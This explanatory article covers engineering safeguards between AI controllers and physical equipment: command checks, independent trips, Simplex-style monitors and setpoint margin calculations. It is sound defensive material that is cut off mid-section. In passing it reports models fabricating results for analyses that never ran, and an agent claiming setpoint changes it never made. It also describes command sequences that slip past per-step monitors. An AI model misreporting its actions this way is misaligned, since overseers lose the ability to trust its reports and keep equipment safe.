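# Safety margins and the final check between an AI model and physical equipment

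## What stands between an AI model and the equipment it controls?

A large language model produces text. Before that text can change the temperature of a tank or move a robot arm, other software has to read it, turn it into a command and send that to a machine. The harness is everything the command passes through on its way to the machine, including the checks on it. A command check is a rule in the harness that accepts, alters or refuses a command before it reaches the machine. Some installations also have a safety trip, a separate device that monitors the equipment instead of the commands and forces it into a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can stay without causing harm. For a heater, that normally means off, with the cooling on. The final check is the last layer that can prevent harm, which is the safety trip if there is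 one and the command check if there isn't.

Researchers have connected language models to an air-handling plant, an ion trap and the motors of an X-ray beamline. A model's written answers about a dangerous action do not always predict what it does when it controls equipment. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot safety, tested six models on eleven hazardous tasks, first with questions about an imagined robot and later with the model controlling a simulated arm. The share of episodes in which the model carried out the hazardous action rose from 14 to 47 percent. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, account for the rise, and the closed models showed no measurable change. The gap therefore depends on the model, but it is still a good reason not to accept a chat transcript in place of a check between the model and the equipment.

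### Where the idea and the word come from

Factories had interlocks long before they had software. Opening the guard on a press, for example, triggers a switch that cuts the motor, whatever the operator is doing at the controls. Process plants have similar automatic trips for pressure, level and temperature, and keep them separate from the ordinary control system so that a control fault does not disable them. In aircraft, flight envelope protection limits what a pilot's stick movements can do, which keeps the aircraft within the speeds and angles at which it can fly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) groups such systems under the term run time assurance: a monitor checks the state of the machine and the output of a controller that has not been fully verified, and a backup replaces that output when it would lead to harm. The paper opens with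 an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot had passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The approach is attractive for language models because the system worked without diagnosing what was wrong with the pilot.

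*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the Old French for armour and war gear to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, then to the test harness in software engineering (scripts that run a program under controlled conditions) and the evaluation harness that runs a model through a benchmark. With coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own, the word came to mean the layer that surrounds the model while it works. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes in that layer what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it has to stop. de Macedo's definition also requires at least one control that "does not depend on the mere obedience of the model". Roboticists then borrowed the term. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists several physical harnesses, including Thea, which adapts a coding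 agent's harness to robots and returns exit codes that report the result of each action. According to *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026), a physical harness must also enforce timing and safety constraints and coordinate the lower-level controllers.

### One command on its way to the heater

A language model could control the temperature of liquid in a steel vessel fitted with an electric heater, a cooling coil and a thermometer. It reads the temperature at intervals and sets the heater's power, from 0 to 100 percent, to keep the liquid at the temperature the process needs. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports a similar benchtop experiment, in which language-model agents regulate the average temperature of two heaters while a fan cools one of them. In the vessel example, the model now proposes "heater to 80 percent".

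The model's command is at first only text. The harness has to parse it by finding the command in the model's output and extracting the device and the value. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes failures at this stage in a system for the X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory. Different models write the same command in different formats, and the gateway that carries their output can drop a command without reporting it. Models then wrote up complete results, with tables and file sizes, for analyses that had never run. The fix was a parser that accepts several formats and a rule in code that blocks any result unless a command was executed to produce it.

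The command check comes next. For the vessel, a few lines of code check that the model is allowed to set the heater, that 80 is within the permitted range, that the change from the present setting is small enough, and that enough time has passed since the last change. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, run similar checks in a fixed order on an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. They also check whether a person has recently sent the plant a command, which many designers would forget to do. These rules have to be in code because a model may not follow a limit stated in its prompt. In simulated trials by Tripathi and colleagues, a prompt alone let 15 of 200 dangerous motor commands through, while coded checks let none through. Some harnesses also require a person's approval at this point. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, describe an assistant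 at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, where facility policy requires human approval before the assistant writes to the control system.

An accepted command goes to a controller, the industrial computer or power regulator that switches the current. The heater acts on it, and sensors report the result. The number can change at any of these steps. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulate a chemical plant with a heated reactor and keep four separate values for every input: what the ordinary controller requests, what stands after the supervising agent's intervention, what stands after the safety interlocks, and what the equipment delivers. For the vessel, with illustrative figures and before any trip acts, the values can part company like this:

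| Situation | Model proposes | Command check passes on | Heater delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Jump too large, from 20% | 100% | nothing | 20% |
| Heater switch stuck at full power | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Only a measurement can distinguish these situations. Joo and Kim's software therefore writes each accepted value, reads it back from the plant and records the command whether or not it went through. The model's own account can't replace this check. In one of their runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its messages reported changing a setpoint (the target that a controller tries to hold) five times and gave read-back values for four of those changes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states the general rule that a system should compare the observed state with the goal and the constraints, rather than just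 ask the model whether it believes it succeeded.

### Judging commands and watching the vessel

The vessel has two protections, the command check in the harness and a safety trip. The trip has its own temperature sensor and its own contactor, a heavy relay in the heater's supply cable. When the liquid reaches the trip temperature, the contactor opens, the heater loses power and the cooling starts. No command passes through the trip, and the model has no connection to it.

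The stuck switch in the table shows why the command check can't replace the trip. The model asks for 40 percent power and the check allows it because the command is acceptable, but the liquid goes on heating at full power. Vyas and Mercangöz include this fault in their simulated plant, where the reactor's heating jams at its maximum instead of its normal level of 0.61 of the maximum. Their agents may request reactor temperatures between 325 and 340 kelvin, but they state explicitly that such a range does not guarantee that the process stays within safe limits. A separate interlock stops the heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 kelvin, and the agents cannot change that threshold or suppress the interlock.

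Problems can also build up slowly. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a heat-generating reactor in which fouling gradually reduces heat transfer. The cooling valve opens further until it is fully open, after which cooling alone cannot hold the temperature. A setpoint that was harmless in the morning may be impossible to hold by evening, even though it still passes every check on its numerical value. A better check could also consider the state of the cooling, and Hobbs and colleagues' run time assurance does use the machine's state as well as the command. Such a check depends on a good enough model of the plant.

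Trips also have weaknesses. A temperature trip acts only once the liquid is too hot, so it doesn't stop a command that ruins the batch at a moderate temperature. It also needs working equipment to carry out its action. In the simulated plant, an interlock can order a vent valve fully open while a fault prevents the valve from opening any further. This is why the vessel's trip has its own contactor. If the trip only signalled the heater's controller to turn down, it would have no effect when the heater's switch was stuck. Vyas and Mercangöz also let their interlocks read the true state of the simulation, whereas real trips rely on sensors that drift and fail.

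Some harnesses monitor the equipment themselves, much as a trip does. In *D-World* (2026), the software between the agents and a robot compares the arm's measured positions with the predicted ones and halts the motion when they differ by too much. Because this check runs inside the harness, a crash of the harness could also disable the emergency stop.

Many present deployments have only a command check, so that check is the final one, whether or not its designers intended it to be. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software filter as the single enforcement point between a model and the control system of an ion trap, an apparatus that holds charged atoms in electric fields. The filter first runs each script in simulation and compares every operation with limits for the device concerned. The agent has no interface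 at all to the oven that supplies the atoms. Withholding the interface is a sound safeguard for the oven, but it can't be used for a vessel whose heater the model is there to control.

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on the layers below the agent. The agent moves real motors at a beamline, and the paper states that neither the agent nor its tools are part of the safety envelope. Limits in the device controllers and independent hardware systems for radiation and access block unsafe commands, whether they come from a model or a human operator. Much commercial equipment also has a thermal cut-out or a limit switch, so a deployment that its builders describe as purely software may contain a trip they never thought about. They would have to establish whether that trip would act in time for the new use.

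### Demands, layers and the safety case

In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a check has to act to prevent harm. If a process would overheat twice a year without its trip, the trip faces two demands a year. The number of refusals is a poor measure of the number of demands. Joo and Kim's software refused 25 of 61 commands, but 15 of the 25 named a setpoint that the test run did not allow, and in 11 of those 15 it was a chilled-water setting that the plant's own documentation advises adjusting. Few of these commands would necessarily have caused harm.

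The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a check does not act when a demand occurs. A value of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands on average. Risk reduction is the inverse, here 1/0.01 = 100. With two demands a year, the process behind such a trip would suffer

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 accidents a year,

or one in fifty years, where it would otherwise have had a hundred.

Layers of protection are separate barriers against the same accident, each able to prevent it alone. Suppose the command check fails on one demand in 10 and the trip on one in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on one demand in 1,000, a risk reduction factor of 1,000. This multiplication is valid only if the layers have no common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables both. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) claims that two software layers, permissions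 and sandboxing (a hard boundary on what a program can touch), are independent because they constrain an agent in different places. If both run on one computer, a single fault there could disable both, so the claim needs more support.

Each layer must also be able to respond to the demand in question, which is easier to overlook. The command check has a probability of failure of 1 against a heater stuck at full power, no matter how well it catches bad commands. Only the trip then reduces the risk to the vessel, by a factor of 100, and a vessel without a trip has no risk reduction.

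A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes a claim, such as that the vessel will overheat less than once in 1,000 years of operation, and supports it with the expected demands, the failure probability of each layer and the tests behind those figures. The use determines how demanding the claim must be. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means one event in a billion flight hours. A safety case can also cover more than the machinery. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents a template from its joint centre with the University of York that covers the social setting of an AI system as well as the technical one.

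Nobody is going to test a language model for a billion hours, and a new version would need testing from the start. But Hobbs and colleagues note that a simple protective mechanism is generally easier to verify than a complex controller, and does not need to be verified again when the controller changes. They add that some confidence in the controller is still necessary. The arithmetic above supports this, because a model that caused twenty demands a year instead of two would raise the accident rate from one in fifty years to one in five, with the same trip.

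## What is the harness meant to guarantee?

A safety case needs an exact claim. For a layer like the harness, control engineers claim that the equipment always stays in a recoverable state, meaning one from which a trusted backup can still bring it to a safe state. This must hold whatever commands the model proposes, including nonsensical ones. The backup is a simple controller or a fixed action. For the vessel, it is to turn the heater off and the cooling on, which either the harness or the safety trip can do.

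### Why "within range" is weaker

A state can look fine and already be hopeless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but no driver could stop it in time. If the car is a distance d from the wall, moves at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it is recoverable when

v² ≤ 2ad.

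A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash if it starts braking only 24 metres from an obstacle.

The vessel has the same problem, because heat takes time to move. When the heater goes off, the liquid keeps warming for a while, since the heating element and the steel around it are still hotter than the liquid. Some illustrative figures make this concrete. Let the safety limit be 100 °C, let T be the temperature of the liquid, and let s be the number of degrees that the stored heat would still add to it. Then

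E = T + s

is the temperature the liquid would reach if the heater went off now and nothing else happened. The vessel counts as recoverable when E is at most 100. (This is a little cautious, because the cooling would rescue some hotter states.) With the cooling off, E can rise each minute by 0.03 °C for every percent of heater power, plus up to 0.6 °C from a mild reaction in the liquid. With the heater off and the cooling on, E does not rise.

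Suppose the thermometer reads 88 °C and the model proposes 80 percent power for the next minute. If the heater has been running hard, s might be 10, so E is 98 and could reach 98 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 101. If the heater has only just started, s might be 2, and E would reach 93 at most. The command and the thermometer reading are the same in both cases, but the command is safe only in the second. A range check accepts it in both, because 80 lies between 0 and 100.

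Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) prove in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* that a check that receives only the text of a command cannot be reliable when the command is safe in one state and unsafe in another. It gives the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. Answering at random doesn't help, since on average it also gets one of the two right. For example, the rules they wrote for a mixing tank allow the test command "Switch the heater on" at 40 °C and forbid it at 92 °C. A check that also receives the machine's state can get both right, though it may still fail to. It must receive enough of the state, which in the vessel would include the stored heat as well as the liquid's temperature.

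On some equipment, range checks come close to the full guarantee. Tripathi and colleagues check five things before any motor command at their beamline: the limit switches, the permitted positions, whether the move exceeds half the range, the speed, and the duration of a continuous move. A slow motor stage stops almost in place when the current is cut, so nearly every allowed state is recoverable. Range checks guarantee less for a heavy robot arm, which can keep moving after the power is cut, or a hot steel vessel, which stays hot.

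### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for keeping a machine in its recoverable states is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software safely while the system was running. The architecture has three parts. The advanced controller, here the language model, does the useful work and doesn't have to be trusted. The baseline controller is the trusted backup. The decision module chooses which of the two controls the machine.

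The decision rule is to accept a command only if the worst-case next state is still recoverable, and otherwise to use the backup. In symbols, let x be the present state, u the proposed command and w a disturbance, such as the heat from the reaction. The designers have to specify a set W of disturbances that they are prepared for. Let f(x, u, w) be the state at the next check, b(x) the backup's command, and R the set of recoverable states. Before the system runs, the designers must establish two facts:

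1. Every state in R is an allowed state.
2. If x is in R, then f(x, b(x), w) is in R for every w in W. The backup, in other words, never leaves R.

At each step the decision module then applies this rule:

- If f(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W, send u.
- Otherwise, send b(x).

The guarantee follows by induction. We assume the vessel starts in R and show that each step keeps it there. Suppose it is in R at step k. The module sends the model's command u only after checking that every possible next state is in R. If it sends b(x) instead, fact 2 puts the next state in R. Either way, the vessel is in R at step k + 1, and so at every later step. By fact 1, it is never in a forbidden state at a check.

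The proof contains no assumption about u, so it holds whether the command came from a careful model, a confused one or one that an attacker controls. The difficulty is all in R, f and b. For the vessel, fact 2 means that E does not rise with the heater off and the cooling on, which an engineer can test in an afternoon. Fact 2 is harder to establish for most machines. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, and point out that without the verification all the safety guarantees are lost.

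One way to do the verification is with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more throughout the safe set, and that the backup never lets fall below zero. For the vessel, h = 100 − T − s would do. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses the certificate twice, first to prove that the backup is safe and then to derive the condition for switching to it. The experiments are on simulated microgrids, small electricity networks, whose advanced controllers are neural networks. The method also works with an approximate description of the physics, provided that the designers can bound its error. That matters for a real vessel, where nobody knows the exact figure for the stored heat. (Control barrier functions, a close relative, turn such an h into a limit on each command.)

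A harness can copy the layout of Simplex without getting its formal guarantees. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice to industrial plants, the model proposes an action and an independent evaluator judges it. The paper cites Simplex as a precedent but states that its own evaluator does not inherit those guarantees. The same caution applies to any harness that has a check and a fallback but no written definition of R.

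### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid having to prove the backup safe in advance. Its decision module checks whole plans rather than single commands, and always keeps in store a plan it has already checked.

For the vessel, the model might propose 80 percent. An unverified planner extends this into a complete plan: 80 percent for one minute, then heater off and cooling on for good. The decision module simulates the plan under every disturbance in W. If the vessel stays in allowed states forever, the paper calls the plan permanently safe, and the module replaces the old plan with it and sends the new plan's first command. If the plan fails the test or the calculation takes too long, the module discards it and sends the next command of the old plan, which here is heater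 off and cooling on.

The induction now runs over the stored plan instead of the state. The module starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it has a safe plan at every step. The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the plan, so a language model could write the backup plan as well as the command. The system would be just as safe, but the module would refuse the model's proposals more often.

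In one case study, fifteen simulated F-16s fly across a circle towards each other. Two of them collide when neural networks alone control the aircraft. With the decision module in place, the aircraft stay 1,500 feet apart and fall into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The drawback is that the module needs a model of the physics that is accurate and fast enough to run between commands. It also needs plans that end safely, such as a car pulling over and stopping, or aircraft flying in separate circles until a person steps in. Predictive safety filters use a similar idea. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), they verify that a feasible path exists from the next state to some small region already known to be safe. For the single vessel, this approach is probably more complex than necessary, because the backup is two switches and the advance proof is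 short. It would make more sense for a plant where several reactors share one supply of cooling water and the right backup for each depends on what the others are doing.

### Refuse, clip, switch or stop

A check that finds a command unacceptable still has to do something, and the choice matters. For example, the model might propose raising the heater from 60 to 80 percent when the vessel is at 88 °C, E is at 98 and the cooling is off.

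| Response | Heater | Cooling | Highest possible E after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip to the permitted range of 0 to 100 | 80% | off | 101.0 °C |
| Refuse, and keep the last setting | 60% | off | 100.4 °C |
| Clip to the largest recoverable power | 46% | off | just under 100 °C |
| Stop everything | 0% | off | 98.6 °C |
| Switch to the backup | 0% | on | 98.0 °C |

Refusal here takes the vessel out of its recoverable states, even though it looks like the cautious option. The heater keeps running at 60 percent while the harness waits for a better proposal.

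The problem is worse when the refused command was the right one. Suppose that in the same situation the model proposes turning the heater off and the cooling on. The command check has a rule against changing the power by more than 20 points at a time, a sensible defence against wild jumps. Going from 60 to 0 breaks that rule, so the check refuses the whole command. The refusal keeps the cooling off, so E can again reach 100.4, which is the accident the check was meant to prevent. A designer can avoid this in two ways. The check can test "keep the last setting" like any other command, to see whether the next state would be recoverable. It can also always let the backup action through, whatever the other rules are. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem because a refusal leaves a checked plan running.

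Stopping may not be safe either. With the heater and the cooling both off, the reaction can still add 0.6 °C a minute, and the vessel could pass 100 °C in the fourth minute. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe loiter circles as its backup. The choice of backup also determines which states are recoverable. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares a moving vehicle that can only brake with one that can only swerve, and each manoeuvre can recover from some states that the other can't. Its method simulates several backups at once and counts a state as safe if any of them works.

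Reducing the power only to the highest level from which the system can still recover interferes least with the model's commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general form of this method, active set invariance filtering, which solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe command closest to the proposed one. One drawback with a language model is that the command it sends may differ from the one carried out, as when 80 percent power is reduced to 46. If the harness doesn't report the change, the model may infer that the heater is weak and command more power.

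Switching is cruder. Near the boundary, the system can flip back and forth between the two controllers, an effect called chatter, which would wear out the vessel's contactor. Hobbs and colleagues say the optimising filters avoid chatter, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists it as a drawback of those filters, so either design is worth testing on the actual equipment. A simple remedy for chatter in a switching design is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a release condition holds, such as E falling below 90 or an operator pressing a reset button. A latch seems a good fit for a language model, which may repeat a refused command every few seconds.

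The response can itself be a hazard. Full cooling is harmless for the steel vessel, but it might crack a glass-lined one. The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system does not pull up during aerial refuelling, for example.

### What has to be true for the proof to hold

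The sensors have to give true readings. If the liquid level drops below the vessel's thermometer, the thermometer measures the air above the liquid, and the harness keeps calculating a safe-looking value of E. A bad reading can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could have made the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system monitors its inputs and does not act when a supporting subsystem has failed. The vessel's harness can instead start the backup when a temperature is missing or implausible, because switching the heater off doesn't depend on any reading.

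The physics in f has to be right, or wrong only by a known amount. Suppose someone drains half the liquid without updating the harness. The same power now heats the remaining liquid about twice as fast, and the heat stored in the steel raises its temperature by twice as many degrees. The 46 percent that the table lists as just acceptable would then take the vessel past the limit, even though the proof is still correct for a full vessel.

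The check must be faster than the process. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, describe how they came across this condition. They work at NASA and were proving a version of Simplex in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. In their example, one drone follows another and brakes when it gets too close. Their proof needed an additional requirement, that the time between checks be no longer than

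(V_max − V_min) / A,

where V_max and V_min are the drones' highest and lowest speeds and A is the braking rate. With speeds between 5 and 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that allows two seconds. The vessel's figures assume a check every minute. If the harness hangs for five minutes with the heater at 46 percent, E can rise by almost 10 °C. The usual protection is a watchdog, a timer that switches the heater off unless a fresh check arrives in time.

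The proof also assumes that u is what the machine receives, so there can be no other path to the actuator. This assumption fails if an operator turns up the heater at a local panel or if the heater switch sticks, as in the earlier example.

Finally, the backup has to work. If a maintenance crew has closed the cooling-water valve, fact 2 is false and E can rise even with the heater off. This failure is easy to miss because the backup seldom runs, so a plant can operate for months with a broken one. A crash can also disable the backup and the main controller together. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BlueBox, which runs the two on isolated hardware for this reason.

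### When the state changes after the check

The rule uses the state x at the moment of the check, but the command takes effect later. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this the execution gap. In their example, a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second to produce the command, which may then wait for an operator to confirm it. Meanwhile, someone pauses the line to clear a jam. The command that arrives is well formed but based on a situation that no longer exists. Human approval, which many people would add for safety, lengthens the gap.

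Their experiments, on emulated and physical equipment with software controllers, tested where the last check has to run. A check that used a copy of the plant's state always left an unprotected interval, so it could miss an operator's pause that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owns the state closed the interval, and only for that controller's own state. A faster check elsewhere would have shortened the interval but not removed it.

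An ordinary interlock in the controller can still let through a command based on an outdated state. If the operator pauses the line, clears the jam and resumes before the model's command arrives, the interlock lets it through, even though the model chose it before the pause. D'Agati and colleagues catch this with version numbers. The command carries the version of the state it was based on, and the controller executes it only if that version hasn't changed. One number for the whole plant turned out to be too crude, because unrelated updates could cancel every valid command. A constantly changing temperature would cause the same problem, so for such signals they had to tie the version to whether a condition was true. For the vessel, that condition could be "E is below 97", checked in the controller that switches the heater.

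### Commands that are safe one at a time

*SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on software agents, defines a failure in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the sequence causes harm. Reading an internal document is safe, and so is sending an email, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email may leak them. The paper concludes that a monitor that judges each step independently cannot detect such a failure.

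The same thing can happen with the vessel when E starts at 90, the heater starts at 20 percent, and the check enforces the range and the limit of 20 percentage points per change. The model sends commands for 40, 60, 80 and then 100 percent, one minute apart, and every command passes. In the worst case, E rises to 91.8, 94.2, 97.2 and then 100.8.

The Simplex rule also judges one command at a time, but it stops this sequence at the fourth command. The state already reflects the effect of the earlier commands, so the rule doesn't need a record of them. The induction covers every possible sequence, including long ones and ones designed to evade the rule. The conclusion in *SafetyDrift* is therefore right for monitors that ignore the history, but too strong for a monitor whose state records the relevant part of it.

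That condition is easy to fail. Suppose the product in the vessel spoils after a total of three hours above 80 °C. Neither T nor s records that total, so the model could warm the batch for twenty minutes at a time, always well inside R, and ruin it the tenth time. To prevent this, the designers would have to add a running total to the state and a limit on it to the allowed states, which they can do only for harms they have thought of.

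### What the guarantee leaves out

The harness doesn't guarantee that any useful work gets done. Mehmood and colleagues note that a decision module that rejects every new plan is trivially safe. They prove separately that the untrusted controller stays in charge throughout if three strict conditions hold: every command is recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real systems fall short of this because the proofs behind R are conservative. Maderbacher and colleagues found that a region that is too small causes needless switches to the backup, so their system tries to enlarge it during operation by proving further states safe as the controller reaches them. Switching was not overly cautious in the microgrid experiments, where it happened on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

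Needless interventions are a safety problem too. When the F-16 system was in development, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers had test pilots fly at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

The harness also doesn't guarantee good judgement, because the check doesn't assess whether a command makes sense. A model can hold the liquid at 40 °C for a week, or cook the wrong recipe at a safe temperature, without leaving R.

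The harness also doesn't protect against hazards that nobody wrote down. The vessel's allowed states are defined to prevent overheating. If the liquid gives off a poisonous vapour at 70 °C, the harness will still let the model hold it at 75 °C all day, and the proof will remain correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style layer because testing and verification before deployment can't ensure that a system meets only the situations its designers anticipated. That is a good reason to have one, but the layer's monitors and safety constraints come from the same work before deployment. It can handle an unexpected command only if the designers have already listed the harm that the command would do.

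## How is a safety margin defined and calculated?

The Simplex proof takes the set of recoverable states as given, but on a real vessel someone has to use that set to choose the temperature at which a device acts. That temperature must be below the one that causes harm, because thermometers are inaccurate, relays take time to open, and hot steel keeps warming the liquid after the heater goes off. A check's safety margin is the distance between the value at which it acts and the safety limit. Its operating margin is the distance between normal operation and the value at which it acts.

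In the following calculations, the vessel holds an oil with a safety limit of 200 °C instead of the earlier liquid, which had a limit of 100 °C. The figures are again illustrative.

### Four temperatures in order

The vessel normally runs at 175 °C. The command check blocks further heating at 180 °C, the trip cuts the power at 185 °C, and harm becomes likely above 200 °C.

| Check | Acts at | Operating margin | Safety margin |
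|---|---|---|---|
| Command check | 180 °C | 5 °C | 20 °C |
| Safety trip | 185 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C |

The command check acts first because it only limits the heater's power and lets the batch continue, whereas the trip ends the batch. If the two values were swapped, the trip would shut down batches that a small cut in power could have saved. Engineers call the 185 °C value the trip setpoint, which is different from the setpoint that a controller tries to hold.

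The safety limit comes from the equipment and the liquid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most thoroughly documented rules on safety limits. Its regulations, quoted in its draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), define them as the limits on process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. For the vessel, the barrier might be a seal that softens above 200 °C. The regulations also require a setting that triggers automatic action early enough to correct the fault before the variable passes its safety limit. A trip set at 200 °C would fail that requirement because the oil would still be getting hotter when the trip acted.

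### Working back from the limit

The calculation starts at the safety limit and subtracts everything that can happen before the oil stops getting hotter:

trip setpoint = safety limit − measurement uncertainty − change during the response delay − overshoot − allowance

For the vessel, that is

200 − 2 − 6 − 5 − 2 = 185 °C.

The measurement uncertainty is there because the trip's thermometer may read low. Its sensing element may be wrong by 1.5 °C, the electronics that convert the signal by 0.5, and drift since the last calibration may add 1.2. These add up to 3.2 °C, but independent random errors seldom all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore combine them by root-sum-square:

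√(1.5² + 0.5² + 1.2²) = √3.94 ≈ 2 °C.

The response delay is 20 seconds because the thermometer's steel sleeve has to warm up, the trip waits for several high readings to rule out a glitch, and the contactor takes a moment to open. The oil can heat up by at most 0.3 °C a second, so it can rise by up to 6 °C during the delay. The overshoot of 5 °C comes from stored heat that reaches the oil after the power is off. The last 2 °C are an allowance for anything the analysis missed, and their size is a matter of judgement.

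In the worst case the thermometer reads 2 °C low, so the oil is at 187 °C when the trip responds. It rises to 193 °C during the delay and then to 198 °C with the overshoot. These figures hold only for a full vessel. With half the oil drained, both rises double, and the oil reaches 187 + 12 + 10 = 209 °C.

This is a plain version of the method that US nuclear plants use. The current guide, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.105, endorses a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), ANSI/ISA-67.04.01-2018, which ISA lists as reaffirmed in 2025. The 2014 draft, which sets out the intermediate steps most clearly, places an "analytical limit" below the safety limit. The plant's safety analysis shows that the variable will stay within the safety limit if protective action starts before it passes the analytical limit. The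 gap between the two limits covers the delay and the overshoot, so the vessel's analytical limit is 200 − 6 − 5 = 189 °C. Subtracting the measurement uncertainty gives 187 °C, the highest setting that the analysis allows, and subtracting the allowance gives the actual setting, 185 °C. The intermediate values help maintenance technicians distinguish a small deviation, such as a trip set at 186 °C, from a setting such as 188 °C, at which the trip may act too late.

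### How good is the figure for uncertainty?

The NRC's draft distinguishes the setpoint from the "trippoint", the value at which the device actually trips in operation:

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error.

Nobody can know the trip point exactly, because the instruments that measure it have errors and accident conditions may differ from test conditions. The 2 °C for the vessel is therefore a statistical bound on the error. The ISA standard requires each random error term to cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence, a criterion engineers call 95/95.

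The second percentage is needed because the data come from a sample. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten thermometers and finds errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The true spread could easily be larger. For normally distributed errors, standard tables give a multiplier of 3.38 for a sample of ten, so the 95/95 bound is 1.7 °C. With a hundred thermometers and the same standard deviation, the multiplier falls to 2.23 and the bound to 1.1 °C, so more testing alone lowers the bound by 0.6 °C. If there is too little data for this calculation, the standard calls for a cautious bound with a written justification.

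Root-sum-square is valid only for errors that are random and independent. If a hot control room makes the sensing element and its electronics both read low, those two errors should be added directly. The vessel's uncertainty is then √(2.0² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.3 °C.

Drift is harder to calculate. The NRC's guide describes a long discussion about instruments that run for 24 months between calibrations but whose manufacturers specify drift per six months, say 0.25 percent of the measuring range. For a thermometer with a range of 240 °C, that is 0.6 °C per six months. Combining four such periods by root-sum-square gives 1.2 °C, the figure used above, and adding them directly gives 2.4 °C. The smaller figure assumes that the drift in one period is independent of the drift in the next, which isn't true of a sensor that degrades steadily in one direction. With 2.4 °C of drift, the total uncertainty is about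 2.9 °C, and the extra 0.9 °C uses up almost half of the allowance.

Regular calibration shows whether the assumed drift was right. The draft recommends a tolerance that contains 95 percent of the changes expected from a healthy instrument, so about one healthy instrument in twenty fails the test. Overestimating the drift makes the trip setpoint more conservative, but it also makes the calibration test too lenient, so a failing sensor can pass. The draft therefore recommends high estimates of uncertainty for the setpoint and low ones for the test.

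According to the preface to the standard, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), setpoints most often drifted out of compliance because plants had left too little room between the setpoint and the limit. Some plants had set the two equal. A developer who copies the maximum temperature from a data sheet into a command check makes the same mistake. The sensor still drifts even though the value stored in software doesn't, and digital processing adds a delay that the calculation should include.

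### The same calculation in metres

Robots that work near people need a margin of distance. The formula for it comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots whose content is now in the general robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives it as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_p is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before it touches the person. Suppose a robot arm moves towards someone at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in such calculations.

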